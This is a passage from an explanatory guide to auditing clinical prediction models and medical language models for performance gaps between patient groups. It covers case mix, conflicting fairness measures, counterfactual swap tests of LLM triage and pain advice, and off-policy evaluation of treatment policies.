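| 8 of 10 | 0 | −15 to 31 | Too few patients to tell |

The rule is to report "gap found" if the whole interval is above zero, and "no gap found" only if the whole interval is below the gap that matters, here ten points. If the interval includes both zero and ten, there are too few patients to tell. An interval that lies between them, such as 2 to 7, means the gap is real but small. In the last row, the measured sensitivities are identical, yet the data are compatible with a gap of 31 points.

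A result of "too few patients to tell" should lead to action. For high-priority groups, Adu Bonsu suggests collecting more data, using pooled estimates in the meantime, or restricting the model's use until further evaluation. The same options make sense here. A hospital that sees ten events a year in a minority subgroup would need five years to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point gap in sensitivity. Combining data from several hospitals would be faster, but each hospital's counts should still be reported separately, because a model may work well for the group in one hospital and badly in another.

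## Finding out what a performance gap means

A gap that is too large to be chance may still not come from a fault in the model. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of mild cases and 70% of severe cases, whichever group the patient belongs to. In group A, 80% of cases are mild. In group B, 40% are. Then

accuracy in group A = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

accuracy in group B = 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%.

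The eight-point gap comes entirely from case mix. An auditor can confirm this by reweighting group A to match group B's mix, so that each mild case in A counts half as much and each severe case counts three times as much. Group A's accuracy then falls to 78%, the same as group B's.

Case mix can also hide a fault. Suppose instead that A is the sicker group, with 40% of its cases mild, compared with 80% in B. The model is still right in 90% of mild and 70% of severe cases in A, but in B it is right in only 82% of mild and 62% of severe cases. Accuracy is 78% in both groups, although the model makes more mistakes in B at either level of severity. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) found local errors that offset each other in a synthetic version of the data behind the cost-based care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

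### Four ways groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ask whether the best possible model would perform equally well in every group. They define this model as one that gives each patient the true average risk among all patients with the same recorded inputs. They assume that the labels are correct and that the data represent the patients the model will serve.

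They check this model against two common definitions of fairness. Sufficiency means that patients with the same score have the same risk in every group. Separation means that patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, so sensitivity and specificity are each equal across groups at any threshold.

The answer depends on how the groups differ. The examples in the table are illustrations.

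| What differs between the groups | Example | Does the same score mean the same risk? | Are sensitivity and specificity equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics | One group is older, but risk at each age is the same | Yes | No |
| Outcome, given those characteristics | An unrecorded exposure raises one group's risk | Only if the model uses the group as an input | No |
| Prevalence | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same | Only if the model uses the group | Only if the model does not use the group |
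| How the disease presents | Ill patients in one group have less chest pain | Only if the model uses the group | No |

"No" means that the groups' figures can differ even with the best possible model. In the first row, for example, the older group may have more patients whose risk is far above the threshold, and a model catches these easily. Its sensitivity is then higher in the older group even though it predicts every patient's risk correctly.

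In the second and fourth rows, a model that doesn't take group membership as an input averages over patients whose risks differ, so it overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in the other. Adding that input corrects this, but it can't make the disease equally easy to recognise in both groups. When groups differ in several ways at once, as real groups often do, the best model that uses group membership still satisfies sufficiency but may not satisfy separation.

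### Fairness measures that conflict

The prevalence row is the strangest, because including group membership in the model improves one measure but worsens the other. Suppose a disease affects 50% of one group and 10% of another, and the groups are the same size. In both groups, 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients have a certain sign, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 50%.

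A model that doesn't use the group gives everyone with the sign a risk of 77%, although the true risk is 89% in the first group and 47% in the second. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90% in both groups, so it looks fair. A model that uses the group gives the correct risks and therefore flags nobody in the second group, so its sensitivity there is zero.

If the 50% threshold correctly weighs the benefits of treatment against its harms, treating patients with a 47% risk does slightly more harm than good. In that case the second model makes better decisions, though an auditor who looked only at sensitivity would reject it.

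*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers, only 19 of them designed explicitly for healthcare. Some measures require the model to flag the same share of each group, which even a perfectly accurate model won't do if prevalence differs between groups. Only one measure, the subgroup net benefit described in the previous section, was explicitly designed to capture clinical usefulness.

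Matos and colleagues would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group than pursue equality at all costs. They point out that a gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may matter much less, or much more, than one between 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum is worth adding to an audit, but it shouldn't replace the comparison between groups, because a model could meet it for every group and still perform needlessly badly for one.

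Making a measure more equal doesn't necessarily improve anyone's care. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two, and recommends collecting urine with a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. Its developers replaced race in the formula with the duration of fever and any previous urinary infection. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children from 44 percentage points to 14. The catheter recommendation changed for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others. Yet the expected utility of the resulting decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.950 with either version.

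This is good evidence that the two kinds of measure can diverge, but weaker evidence that the change made no difference to children. Anderson and colleagues based utility on medical bills, so an untreated infection counted mainly as the cost of a second visit. The gap in utility between the racial groups also fell by about half. The test data covered 292 children, so the drop could be chance or a real improvement.

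### Comparing like with like

The reweighting in the opening example is a simple case of a more general method. Pfohl and colleagues compare a model's performance in one group with its performance in the whole population, after weighting the population to resemble that group. In symbols,

T_a = E[m(R, Y) | G = a] − M_a

M_a = Σ w × m(R, Y) ÷ Σ w, with w = P(G = a | V).

Here G is the patient's group, R is the model's score, Y is the outcome and m is the performance measure, such as whether the prediction was right. E[m(R, Y) | G = a] is the average performance in group a. V is the control variable, which the auditor wants to hold equal across groups. Each patient's weight, w, is the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a, so patients who resemble the group in V count for more.

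In the opening example, suppose each group has 1,000 patients and V is severity. The 1,200 mild cases include 400 from group B, so each gets a weight of 1/3. The 800 severe cases include 600 from group B, so each gets a weight of 3/4. The weighted accuracy is (1,200 × 1/3 × 90% + 800 × 3/4 × 70%) ÷ 1,000 = 78%. Accuracy in group B is also 78%, so T_B is zero.

The method can use three kinds of control variable, and each tests a different explanation.

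| Control variable (V) | What a T_a of about zero suggests |
|---|---|
| Patient characteristics (X) | Differences in recorded characteristics explain the gap |
| Outcome (Y) | A difference in prevalence explains the gap |
| Score (R) | The same score means the same risk in this group as overall |

The first two readings are simplest for a model that doesn't use the patient's group. If T_a for such a model is far from zero after controlling for all its inputs, patients with the same recorded characteristics have different risks in different groups. Controlling for the score works whether or not the model uses the group.

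T_a understates a group's performance gap because the comparison includes the group itself. If the model were ten points less accurate for group B at both levels of severity, T_B would be only about −4 points, because half of the population is group B. The understatement is smaller for a small minority. It is worse if the control variable almost determines group membership. If nearly everyone in group B is over 80 and nearly everyone in group A is younger, controlling for age compares group B mostly with itself, and T_B will be near zero however badly the model serves group B.

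Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 20,000 test cases for each kind of group difference, and the results generally matched the theory. Their experiments on real data used census records, not clinical ones, to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year and whether they had public health insurance. Personal characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. These results are not evidence of how often case mix explains gaps in clinical models.

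### How a bad model can pass

The main limit of the adjusted comparison is that a badly fitted model can pass it. In the opening example, T_B is zero because the model does equally badly on severe cases in both groups. But suppose the developers trained mostly on mild cases and so missed a better model that would be right in 85% of severe ones. The better model would raise accuracy by nine points in group B and three in group A. The poor fit therefore lowers accuracy more in group B, but the adjusted comparison doesn't detect this.

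Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. If 10% of each group have the event, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk passes, even though it is useless.

An auditor therefore has to ask whether a better model is possible, as well as whether the existing one treats similar patients alike. The auditor can look for a better model by fitting new ones, either with the group as an input or separately for each group, and checking whether predictions improve. This can fail if the group is small. In the income experiment, including ethnicity as an input did not correct the miscalibration for people classed as "Other", but fitting separate models did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that including ethnicity may have failed because this group made up a small share of the data.

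The method is also affected by bias in which patients the data include. If both illness and group membership affect a patient's chance of being included, a model can be well calibrated for every group in the records but miscalibrated for the patients it will serve.

### A model that seemed to work better for Black patients

Case mix can also make a model look better for minority patients. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts whether patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions months after surgery. Of the 24,040 patients in the Michigan data, 1,175 (4.9%) were Black. The model's AUC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients.

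The researchers suspected that differences in the spread of risk within each group explained the performance gap. For example, suppose two groups each have an average risk of 20%, and a model gives every patient exactly the right risk. If half of the first group have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, the AUC is 0.73. If the second group is split evenly between 15% and 25%, the AUC is 0.58, even though the model's risk estimates are just as accurate.

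Black patients in the Michigan data varied more than White patients in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient in the test data to one or two White patients with similar characteristics, without using the outcome. The AUC was 0.88 in White patients matched one to one and 0.89 in those matched two to one. After matching, the difference in AUC between Black and White patients was no longer statistically significant.

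Matching reduced the gap from about 0.07 to 0.05 or 0.04, so more than half of it may remain. The gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because there were fewer White patients. A second model, for patients who had not recently used opioids, had AUCs of 0.71 in Black patients and 0.59 in White patients before matching. This gap also shrank after matching, but it was not statistically significant to begin with.

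The study's results support its warning that a high AUC in a minority group is not reassuring alone. Specificity was lower in Black patients, possibly because persistent opioid use was more common among them (26%, against 20% of White patients). Ladhania and colleagues call the differences in patient characteristics a sign of "upstream bias", bias that enters the data before anyone trains a model. Matching can't show that the differences came from bias, because it would give the same result if they didn't. There could also be label bias, since prescriptions measure access to opioids as well as use of them.

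### When severity is part of the injustice

Suppose group B in the opening example has more severe cases because its patients wait longer for a diagnosis. Adjusting for severity eliminates the eight-point gap, but this seems to hide an injustice, because patients in group B still get the wrong answer more often as a result of unequal care.

In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, Jackson (2019) distinguishes "allowable" differences between groups from those that count as part of a health disparity. An analyst measuring the disparity adjusts only for the allowable ones. His example is blood pressure control. Black patients in the United States more often face barriers to care, and so have more chronic illness by their first visit. A clinic can't change that history but can respond to it, for instance by involving a specialist, so an analyst might reasonably not adjust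 for it. But Black patients are also typically younger, which favours good control, so failing to adjust for age could mask an unjust gap.

Whether to adjust for illness also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Jackson warns that ranking clinics without adjustment could penalise those that treat disadvantaged patients and encourage them to avoid complex cases. In a model audit, the adjusted figure is a better measure of whether the model treats similar patients alike, but a worse measure of how many patients it fails.

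The best reply to the objection is to report the gap both with and without adjustment for the patients' condition. Ross, Inose and colleagues (2024) did this in *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* for doses of methadone and buprenorphine, which treat opioid addiction. In the fourth week, Black patients' average methadone dose was 16.7 mg a day lower than White patients' after adjustment for age and sex. After further adjustment for withdrawal symptoms, other drug use and psychiatric history, it was 13.8 mg lower. The first figure includes differences that existed when patients entered the trial, and the second is closer to the clinicians' contribution. Only 46 Black patients started methadone, so both figures are imprecise, but most of the difference does not seem to come from the patients' recorded condition.

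Adjusting for severity also works only if severity scores mean the same thing in each group, which was the problem with triage scores. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) examined 95,549 intensive care patients and found that Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same organ failure score. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 patients in which three severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. Repeating the adjustment with a different measure of severity, such as individual laboratory results, is safer.

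### Gaps caused by missing information

Sometimes a model lacks information about one group that it has about everyone else. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared health records with what 134,513 Americans said about their own health. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were more likely to report illnesses that were missing from their records. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the condition was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to afford it, and 41% of the rest.

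The researchers then trained a model on 52,046 people's records to predict a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. Its sensitivity was 66.4% for people with no access problems, 58.2% for those who struggled with costs and 57.0% for those who had delayed care. The AUC did not differ significantly between groups. An auditor would expect this pattern if missing diagnoses made some people look healthier than they were and so lowered their scores.

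Giving the model data on who had good access to care helped only slightly. Adding self-reported illnesses raised sensitivity in the cost group to 69.4% and mostly closed the gaps, which suggests that missing information was one cause. Zink and colleagues give intervals less than 1.5 points wide for the original sensitivities, but these must be too narrow, because only about 310 people developed recorded diabetes. The outcome also came from the health record, so the model may have missed undiagnosed cases that the study could not count.

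### From a gap to its likely cause

An auditor can test the main explanations in order, starting with those that would make the later results meaningless.

1. Check whether chance could explain the gap. If the confidence interval is too wide to tell, the next step is more data.
2. Check the labels and measurements. If staff tested one group less, or a device reads differently in it, correct the data or estimate the size of the error before going on.
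3. Check whether the measure is responsible. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, and the AUC depends on the spread of risk. If the gap is absent from calibration and from net benefit adjusted for prevalence, the model may be working as well as it can in both groups.
4. Compare patients with similar characteristics, and report the result next to the unadjusted gap. If the gap closes, case mix is the likely cause. Then try to build a model that does better on the kinds of patient who are common in the group. If that succeeds, the original model was poorly fitted for them.
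5. If the gap remains, compare observed risk among patients with the same score. If it differs between groups, refit the model with the group as an input, or separately for each group. An improvement suggests that the outcome or the presentation of the disease differs between them.
6. Look for missing inputs. Collect the missing facts for a sample of patients, from interviews or other hospitals' records, and see whether they improve the predictions.
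7. Retrain the model several times with increasing numbers of the group's patients. If performance in the group is still rising when all of them are included, the developers probably had too few.

If none of these steps explains the gap, the disease may be harder to predict in this group from the available data, and doctors may need a different test. A gap can have several causes, so an auditor who finds one should measure how much of the gap it leaves unexplained.

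A model with no apparent gap should go through the second and fourth steps too, because biased labels or a favourable case mix can hide a fault. Roy and colleagues note that an audit may also find no gap because it examined the wrong features.

Small groups limit how far anyone can follow the sequence. Dividing the interpreter group's 30 recorded heart attacks into three bands of severity might leave only ten in each, which is too few for a useful adjusted comparison of sensitivity, so chart review would probably reveal more.

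## Testing whether a language model changes its advice with the patient's group

The comparisons so far involve different patients, so auditors have to work out how much of a gap comes from the patients themselves. A language model reads a written description of the case, which an auditor can edit. In a counterfactual swap test, the auditor gives the model the same case twice and changes only the patient's stated group. Case mix can't explain a difference in the advice, and the test doesn't need records from the minority subgroup.

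### Writing the cases

A test case has to leave the model something to judge. In a pilot reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) included the patient's own pain rating in each case and asked four models to assess the pain. The models repeated the patient's number in 61% to 100% of responses. A copied number couldn't reveal bias, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a limb.

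The simplest way to indicate a patient's group is to name it. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) changed only the description of the patient, for example from a 47-year-old man to a 47-year-old Black man. But a developer may have trained the model to be careful with explicit mentions of race, and real notes seldom open with one. A name is a less obvious cue, though it also suggests age, class and region.

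Auditors who use names need several for each group. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models Young and Matthews tested, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. On a scale from 0 to 10, other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points above his but only 0.01 above those for Todd Walsh. An auditor who used only Greg Baker would have reported a bias against White men.

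If a model rates the Black version of a case as more urgent than the White version, it may have raised one rating or lowered the other. A version with no group stated shows which. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used such a baseline to test ten models on children's emergency cases. The researchers added one line at a time about race, language, insurance, housing or other circumstances, and told the models to ignore such facts. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, still changed its triage level 16% of the time. After the researchers trained it further on triage cases, it did so 5% of the time. The training made the model more consistent, but nurses had assigned the triage levels in many of the training cases, so the model could also have learned any bias in their scores.

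Adding a line that states the patient's group also makes the prompt longer, which might change the answer whatever the line says. Testers can check for this with a control version that adds an irrelevant fact of similar length instead.

### Allowing for a model that disagrees with itself

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different advice. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens by running 16 invented cases ten times each, without changing anything, and comparing every pair of runs. Their main model's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the randomness to zero eliminated the disagreement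 in three of four models run on the researchers' own computer, but not in a model they reached through a commercial service.

The researchers call this rate the instability floor. An auditor who finds that 8% of decisions change with the patient's race needs to know the floor for that model and decision to interpret the figure.

A flip rate close to the floor isn't evidence of fairness either. For a yes-or-no decision,

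expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)².

Suppose a model recommends admission 50% of the time for one version of a case and 60% of the time for another that differs only in the patient's group. Two runs of the first version disagree 50% of the time, and two runs of the second disagree 48% of the time, so random variation alone produces an average disagreement of 49%. A run of the first version and a run of the second disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point difference in admissions therefore raises the flip rate, the share of paired runs that disagree, by only one point, and an auditor would almost certainly miss that increase.

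Counting the changes in each direction is much more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would recommend admission only for the second version in about 300 and only for the first in about 200. If group had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal. For triage, auditors should count shifts towards more urgent and less urgent care separately. These counts can still miss a bias that goes one way in some cases and the opposite way in others, so it helps to run each version several times and look at individual cases as well as the total.

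### Deciding whether group is relevant to the case

Sometimes the advice should change with the patient's group, as with the electrocardiogram finding that can be normal in a young Black athlete. It is harder to decide whether advice should change when a patient needs an interpreter. Aljohani and colleagues argue that language shouldn't affect triage unless it changes the severity of the illness or the history available to staff. But a nurse who can't get a clear history may have good reason to be cautious.

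Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance the combinations of group and decision for which a difference would be clinically defensible, and exclude them from any claim of bias. Clinicians should draw up this list before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to think of a medical reason for a difference afterwards. If a case is doubtful, the auditor can report the results with and without it. Young and Matthews did this for a patient with sickle cell disease, which is associated with race in the United States, and their conclusions stayed the same.

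### Nine models in 1,000 emergency cases

In the best-known swap test, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

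Researchers at Mount Sinai compared the models' recommendations for cases that stated the patient's background with those for a version that stated none, and with a baseline derived from physicians. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and often suggested basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income.

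These differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons. But with 1.7 million outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and Mount Sinai describes the models as changing their decisions "occasionally". The mental health result is the most worrying because it is large. The imaging result also matters because it is the clearest example of a disadvantaged group being offered less.

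Random variation is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the researchers also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Individual decisions could still have changed from run to run, but these changes should mostly cancel out across 1,000 cases.

The study covers models available before April 2025, including GPT-4o, and Mount Sinai calls the results a snapshot. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. A hospital choosing a model now should treat the findings as a list of things to test, particularly income and housing, rather than a prediction of what it will find.

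### Pain management in 17 models

Clinicians treat pain less in racial and ethnic minority patients than in White patients, and Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. In November 2026 they ran 17 models in 24 configurations. The models assessed six cases the researchers drafted, and most also assessed 50 that a clinician wrote for the earlier Q-Pain dataset. Each patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and male or female, and either a word or a name indicated the patient's race. The researchers compared every other group with White men on the same case.

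They found no sign of the human pattern. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the Q-Pain cases, every group's average pain rating was within 0.17 points of the average for White men. Six differences remained significant under a more lenient correction within a single configuration, and in all six the model gave Black patients a higher pain rating or offered them opioids more often.

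The models differed far more from one another. The table shows results for some of them on the Q-Pain cases, with race and sex stated in words.

| Model | Pain rating, White men | Offered an opioid, White men | Recommended the high dose, White men | Largest difference in pain rating for any other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (local copy) | 7.51 | 74% | 6% | +0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.59 | 97% | 26% | +0.05 |
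| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.61 | 91% | 33% | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.80 | 100% | 34% | −0.03 |
| Beam 501B | 7.97 | 92% | 48% | +0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.30 | 95% | 50% | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.73 | 99% | 93% | −0.02 |

The high-dose rate ranged from 6% to 93% across models, but changing the patient's group shifted it by less than ten percentage points within any one model. The rate also differed between two setups of the same model. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on the researchers' own computer recommended the high dose for 6% of White men, while a fuller copy on a commercial service recommended it for 31%. The two setups also used different software, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A hospital should therefore test the exact setup it plans to use.

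The evidence is strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioids. In 68 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons of how often models offered an opioid, the data couldn't rule out a difference of five percentage points. More than half of the configurations offered opioids to at least 95% of White men, so they couldn't have offered them much more often to any other group. The clinician's reference answer was also an opioid in all 50 cases, so the study couldn't test whether models are more likely to offer one group opioids it doesn't need.

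The choice of models also limits what we can learn from the audit about current models. It included an open model released in October 2026, but the proprietary models were small ones from 2025, not their developers' strongest. All of them answered short prompts in a fixed format, which is very different from reading a full medical record.

### Teams of models

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct one another's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether this also removes bias, using 120 real emergency cases and five open models. In each team, five copies of a model answered independently, exchanged answers over two rounds and passed them to a final step that made the decision. Depending on the team, every copy saw all the others' answers, or the copies communicated in a ring, in a chain or through a central member.

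Each of the 20 combinations of model and structure had three runs, for a total of 60. In 57 of them, the team's average triage level was more urgent for the Black version of the cases than for the White version. In the other three, the averages were equal.

That count makes the effect sound larger than it is. The average gap in each combination was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale, equivalent to moving two to seven patients in every 100 up by one level. The 60 runs also used the same cases and the same five models, so their results are not independent.

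The direction of the individual changes is more convincing. Before any discussion, the models changed their triage level with the patient's race in 6% to 11% of comparisons, a rate that instability alone could produce. But instability should raise and lower the level equally often, and most of these changes were in the same direction.

| Model | More urgent for Black version (of 1,440) | More urgent for White version (of 1,440) | Average gap before discussion (levels) | Average gap after discussion (levels) |
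|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

Across all 20 combinations, the gap averaged 0.044 of a level both before and after discussion. Discussion didn't remove the bias, which makes sense if all five copies share it.

Wang and colleagues also report that every model had at least one team structure that amplified its gap, but the evidence for this is weak. Copies of a model give their first answers before the structure can affect them, yet Mistral's initial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. Differences of that size can evidently arise by chance, and most of the reported amplification is smaller.

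Telling the final step to disregard race, or removing race from the case description it read, changed the gap by only about 0.02 at most, because the team members had already chosen their triage levels. When the researchers told every member to set stereotypes aside, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the text that every member reads eliminates the gap, but only because the two versions of the case are then identical. In a real record, other details may still indicate the patient's race.

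An auditor has to compare the two versions of a case to find the problem, because the models' explanations didn't reveal it. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 1,983 explanations from cases in which the team's decision changed with race, and none mentioned race.

### Why the results differ

The models in the team study showed bias even when answering alone, so teams did not bring back a bias that newer models had overcome since 2025. Model generation also can't explain the difference between the two 2026 studies, because both tested Llama 3.3 70B. That model favoured the Black version in 99 of its 110 changed triage decisions, but its pain ratings hardly varied by group.

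The task probably accounts for some of the difference. Pain ratings depended mostly on the details of the case, whereas a small influence can change a borderline triage decision. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and also found that the amount of bias depended on the task and the model. In that study, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication, but the Qwen models in the pain audit showed no clear difference by sex.

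The two 2026 studies also contradict each other less than they appear to. For opioid decisions, Young and Matthews treated differences of up to ten percentage points as equivalent to none, and a shift as small as the one in triage could fit within that margin. The differences they did detect were towards more care for Black patients, as in the team study and Mount Sinai's results.

Differences between model generations may still matter over a longer period. An earlier study using the Q-Pain cases found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 differed in their pain treatment by race and gender, and Young and Matthews suggest that later training removed the most direct form of this bias. But they didn't vary income, housing or sexual orientation, so their null result can't show that newer models have stopped making the other distinctions found at Mount Sinai. They cite a triage study that found harmful changes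 linked to homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use, but not to race, language or insurance. An audit limited to race and sex could easily miss the labels that most affect a model's advice.

### Equal advice can still be worse advice

A model that passes a swap test ignores the patient's stated group, which is sometimes a mistake. The rule "A for everyone" in the first section's invented example would pass, although treatment B suits minority patients better. To find this kind of failure, an auditor needs data on how well each treatment works in each group.

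The test also assumes that an illness causes the same symptoms in every group. Suppose a model recognises 90% of heart attacks with chest pain and 60% of those without, whatever the patient's group. If 81% of heart attacks in one group and 62% in another involve chest pain, the model will find about 84% of heart attacks in the first group and 79% in the second. A swap test would show no difference, because both versions of each case have the same symptoms. Auditors can partly fix this by asking clinicians to write cases that reflect how the illness appears in the minority group, then checking whether the advice is correct as well as consistent.

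Real patients may also describe the same symptom in different words. Most test cases are in the standard English of a medical note, but a patient might use a dialect, speak through an interpreter or mention the most important symptom last. Young and Matthews did not test dialect, and they cite research in which models made racist decisions about people based on dialect alone. An auditor can't find out whether a chatbot understands Black patients less well by changing "White" to "Black" in a clinician's summary. To test a tool that patients use directly, the auditor needs messages from real patients in each group and clinicians to judge what the right advice would have been.

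### More urgent care is not always a benefit

A model that triages Black patients as more urgent can harm them and other patients, even if it might seem to help them or make up for unequal treatment by staff. Emergency departments have limited capacity, so moving one patient up the queue makes someone else wait. Unneeded tests and admissions carry risks, and an unneeded mental health referral may distract from the problem that brought the patient in.

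Wang and colleagues compared the models' decisions with the triage levels in the patients' records for 60 of their cases. When the patient's race was changed, every model chose a level above the recorded one more often for the Black version than for the other, with counts ranging from 7 versus 0 to 14 versus 2. The average error was nearly the same for both versions, so comparing accuracy would have missed this difference.

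Whether these patients were over-triaged depends on whether the recorded levels were right. The Boston children's data suggested that staff might underrate how ill some Black patients are. If that happened here, a more urgent level could be closer to the truth for those patients. A swap test can't settle this because it only shows that the stated group changed the decision. Clinicians would have to judge how urgent each case was without knowing the patient's race.

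## Estimating from patient records whether recommended treatments work as well for the minority

To find out whether a model's advice works for a minority group, auditors need to know how patients in that group fare under the recommended treatment and under the alternatives, which a swap test can't show.

How often a model agrees or disagrees with clinicians is weak evidence of whether its recommendations would help patients. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained a treatment policy on 21,189 intensive care stays. By its estimates, 69.9% of clinicians' decisions about fluids and vasopressors were suboptimal, with 99% confidence. When the researchers redefined the reward to include short-term improvement as well as survival, the figure fell to 64.0% for the same decisions. The 99% confidence covers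 only chance variation in the model's own scores, so it doesn't mean that different decisions would have saved anyone.

A better measure is policy value, the average outcome expected if a given policy decided every patient's treatment. For group g,

V_g(π) = E[Y(π(X)) | G = g].

Here X is the patient's recorded state, π(X) is the treatment that policy π recommends in that state, and Y(t) is the outcome the patient would have with treatment t. Each record contains the outcome of only one treatment, so auditors have to infer the outcomes of the others from similar patients. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's value from the records of patients whom clinicians treated by other rules.

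### Defining the comparison

The auditor starts by choosing one decision at a specific point in care. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of how much diuretic to give hospital patients with acute heart failure whose kidneys begin to fail. The target population is every patient for whom that decision arises, and the model may use only what staff knew at the time. Fixing the moment also makes it easier to list what could have influenced the clinician's choice.

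The auditor should compare the model with current care, treating everyone, and treating no one. The last two are included because a model can improve on current care and still do worse than a rule that needs no model. The comparisons should be made separately within each group, because an older group will have lower survival than a younger one under almost any policy.

In the invented example below, a hospital has records of 400 minority patients, and clinicians gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

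| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Given the drug | 40 | 160 |
| Survived with the drug | 38 of 40 (95%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Survived without it | 144 of 160 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Survival was higher with the drug in both mild and severe cases. But across all 400 patients, 67% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 82% of those who didn't. The drug looks harmful because sicker patients were more likely to receive it, a problem known as confounding by severity.

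### Calculating the policy value

The auditor first estimates each patient's probability of receiving each treatment, given their recorded state. In the example, the probability of receiving the drug is 20% for mild cases and 80% for severe ones. With hundreds of recorded facts per patient, a statistical model has to estimate these probabilities, which researchers call propensity scores.

Inverse-probability weighting then uses only the patients whose actual treatment matched the policy, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it:

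V = Σ (w × Y) ÷ n.

Each patient whose treatment matched the policy gets a weight w of 1 ÷ p, where p is the probability of the treatment that the patient received. Everyone else gets a weight of zero. To estimate the value of treating no one, the auditor gives each of the 160 untreated mild patients a weight of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), so that they stand for all 200 mild patients. Each of the 40 untreated severe patients gets a weight of 5 (1 ÷ 0.2), so that they stand for all 200 severe patients. The estimate is (144 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) ÷ 400 = 70%. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate more stable in small samples.

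Suppose the model under audit recommends the drug for severe cases only. The same method gives these values:

| Policy | Expected survival |
|---|---|
| Treat no one | 70.0% |
| Current care | 74.5% |
| Follow the model | 75.0% |
| Treat everyone | 77.5% |

The model is slightly better than current care for these patients, but treating everyone would be better still.

An alternative is to fit an outcome model, which predicts each patient's outcome under each treatment. The auditor averages its predictions for the treatments that the policy recommends:

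V = Σ q(X, π(X)) ÷ n,

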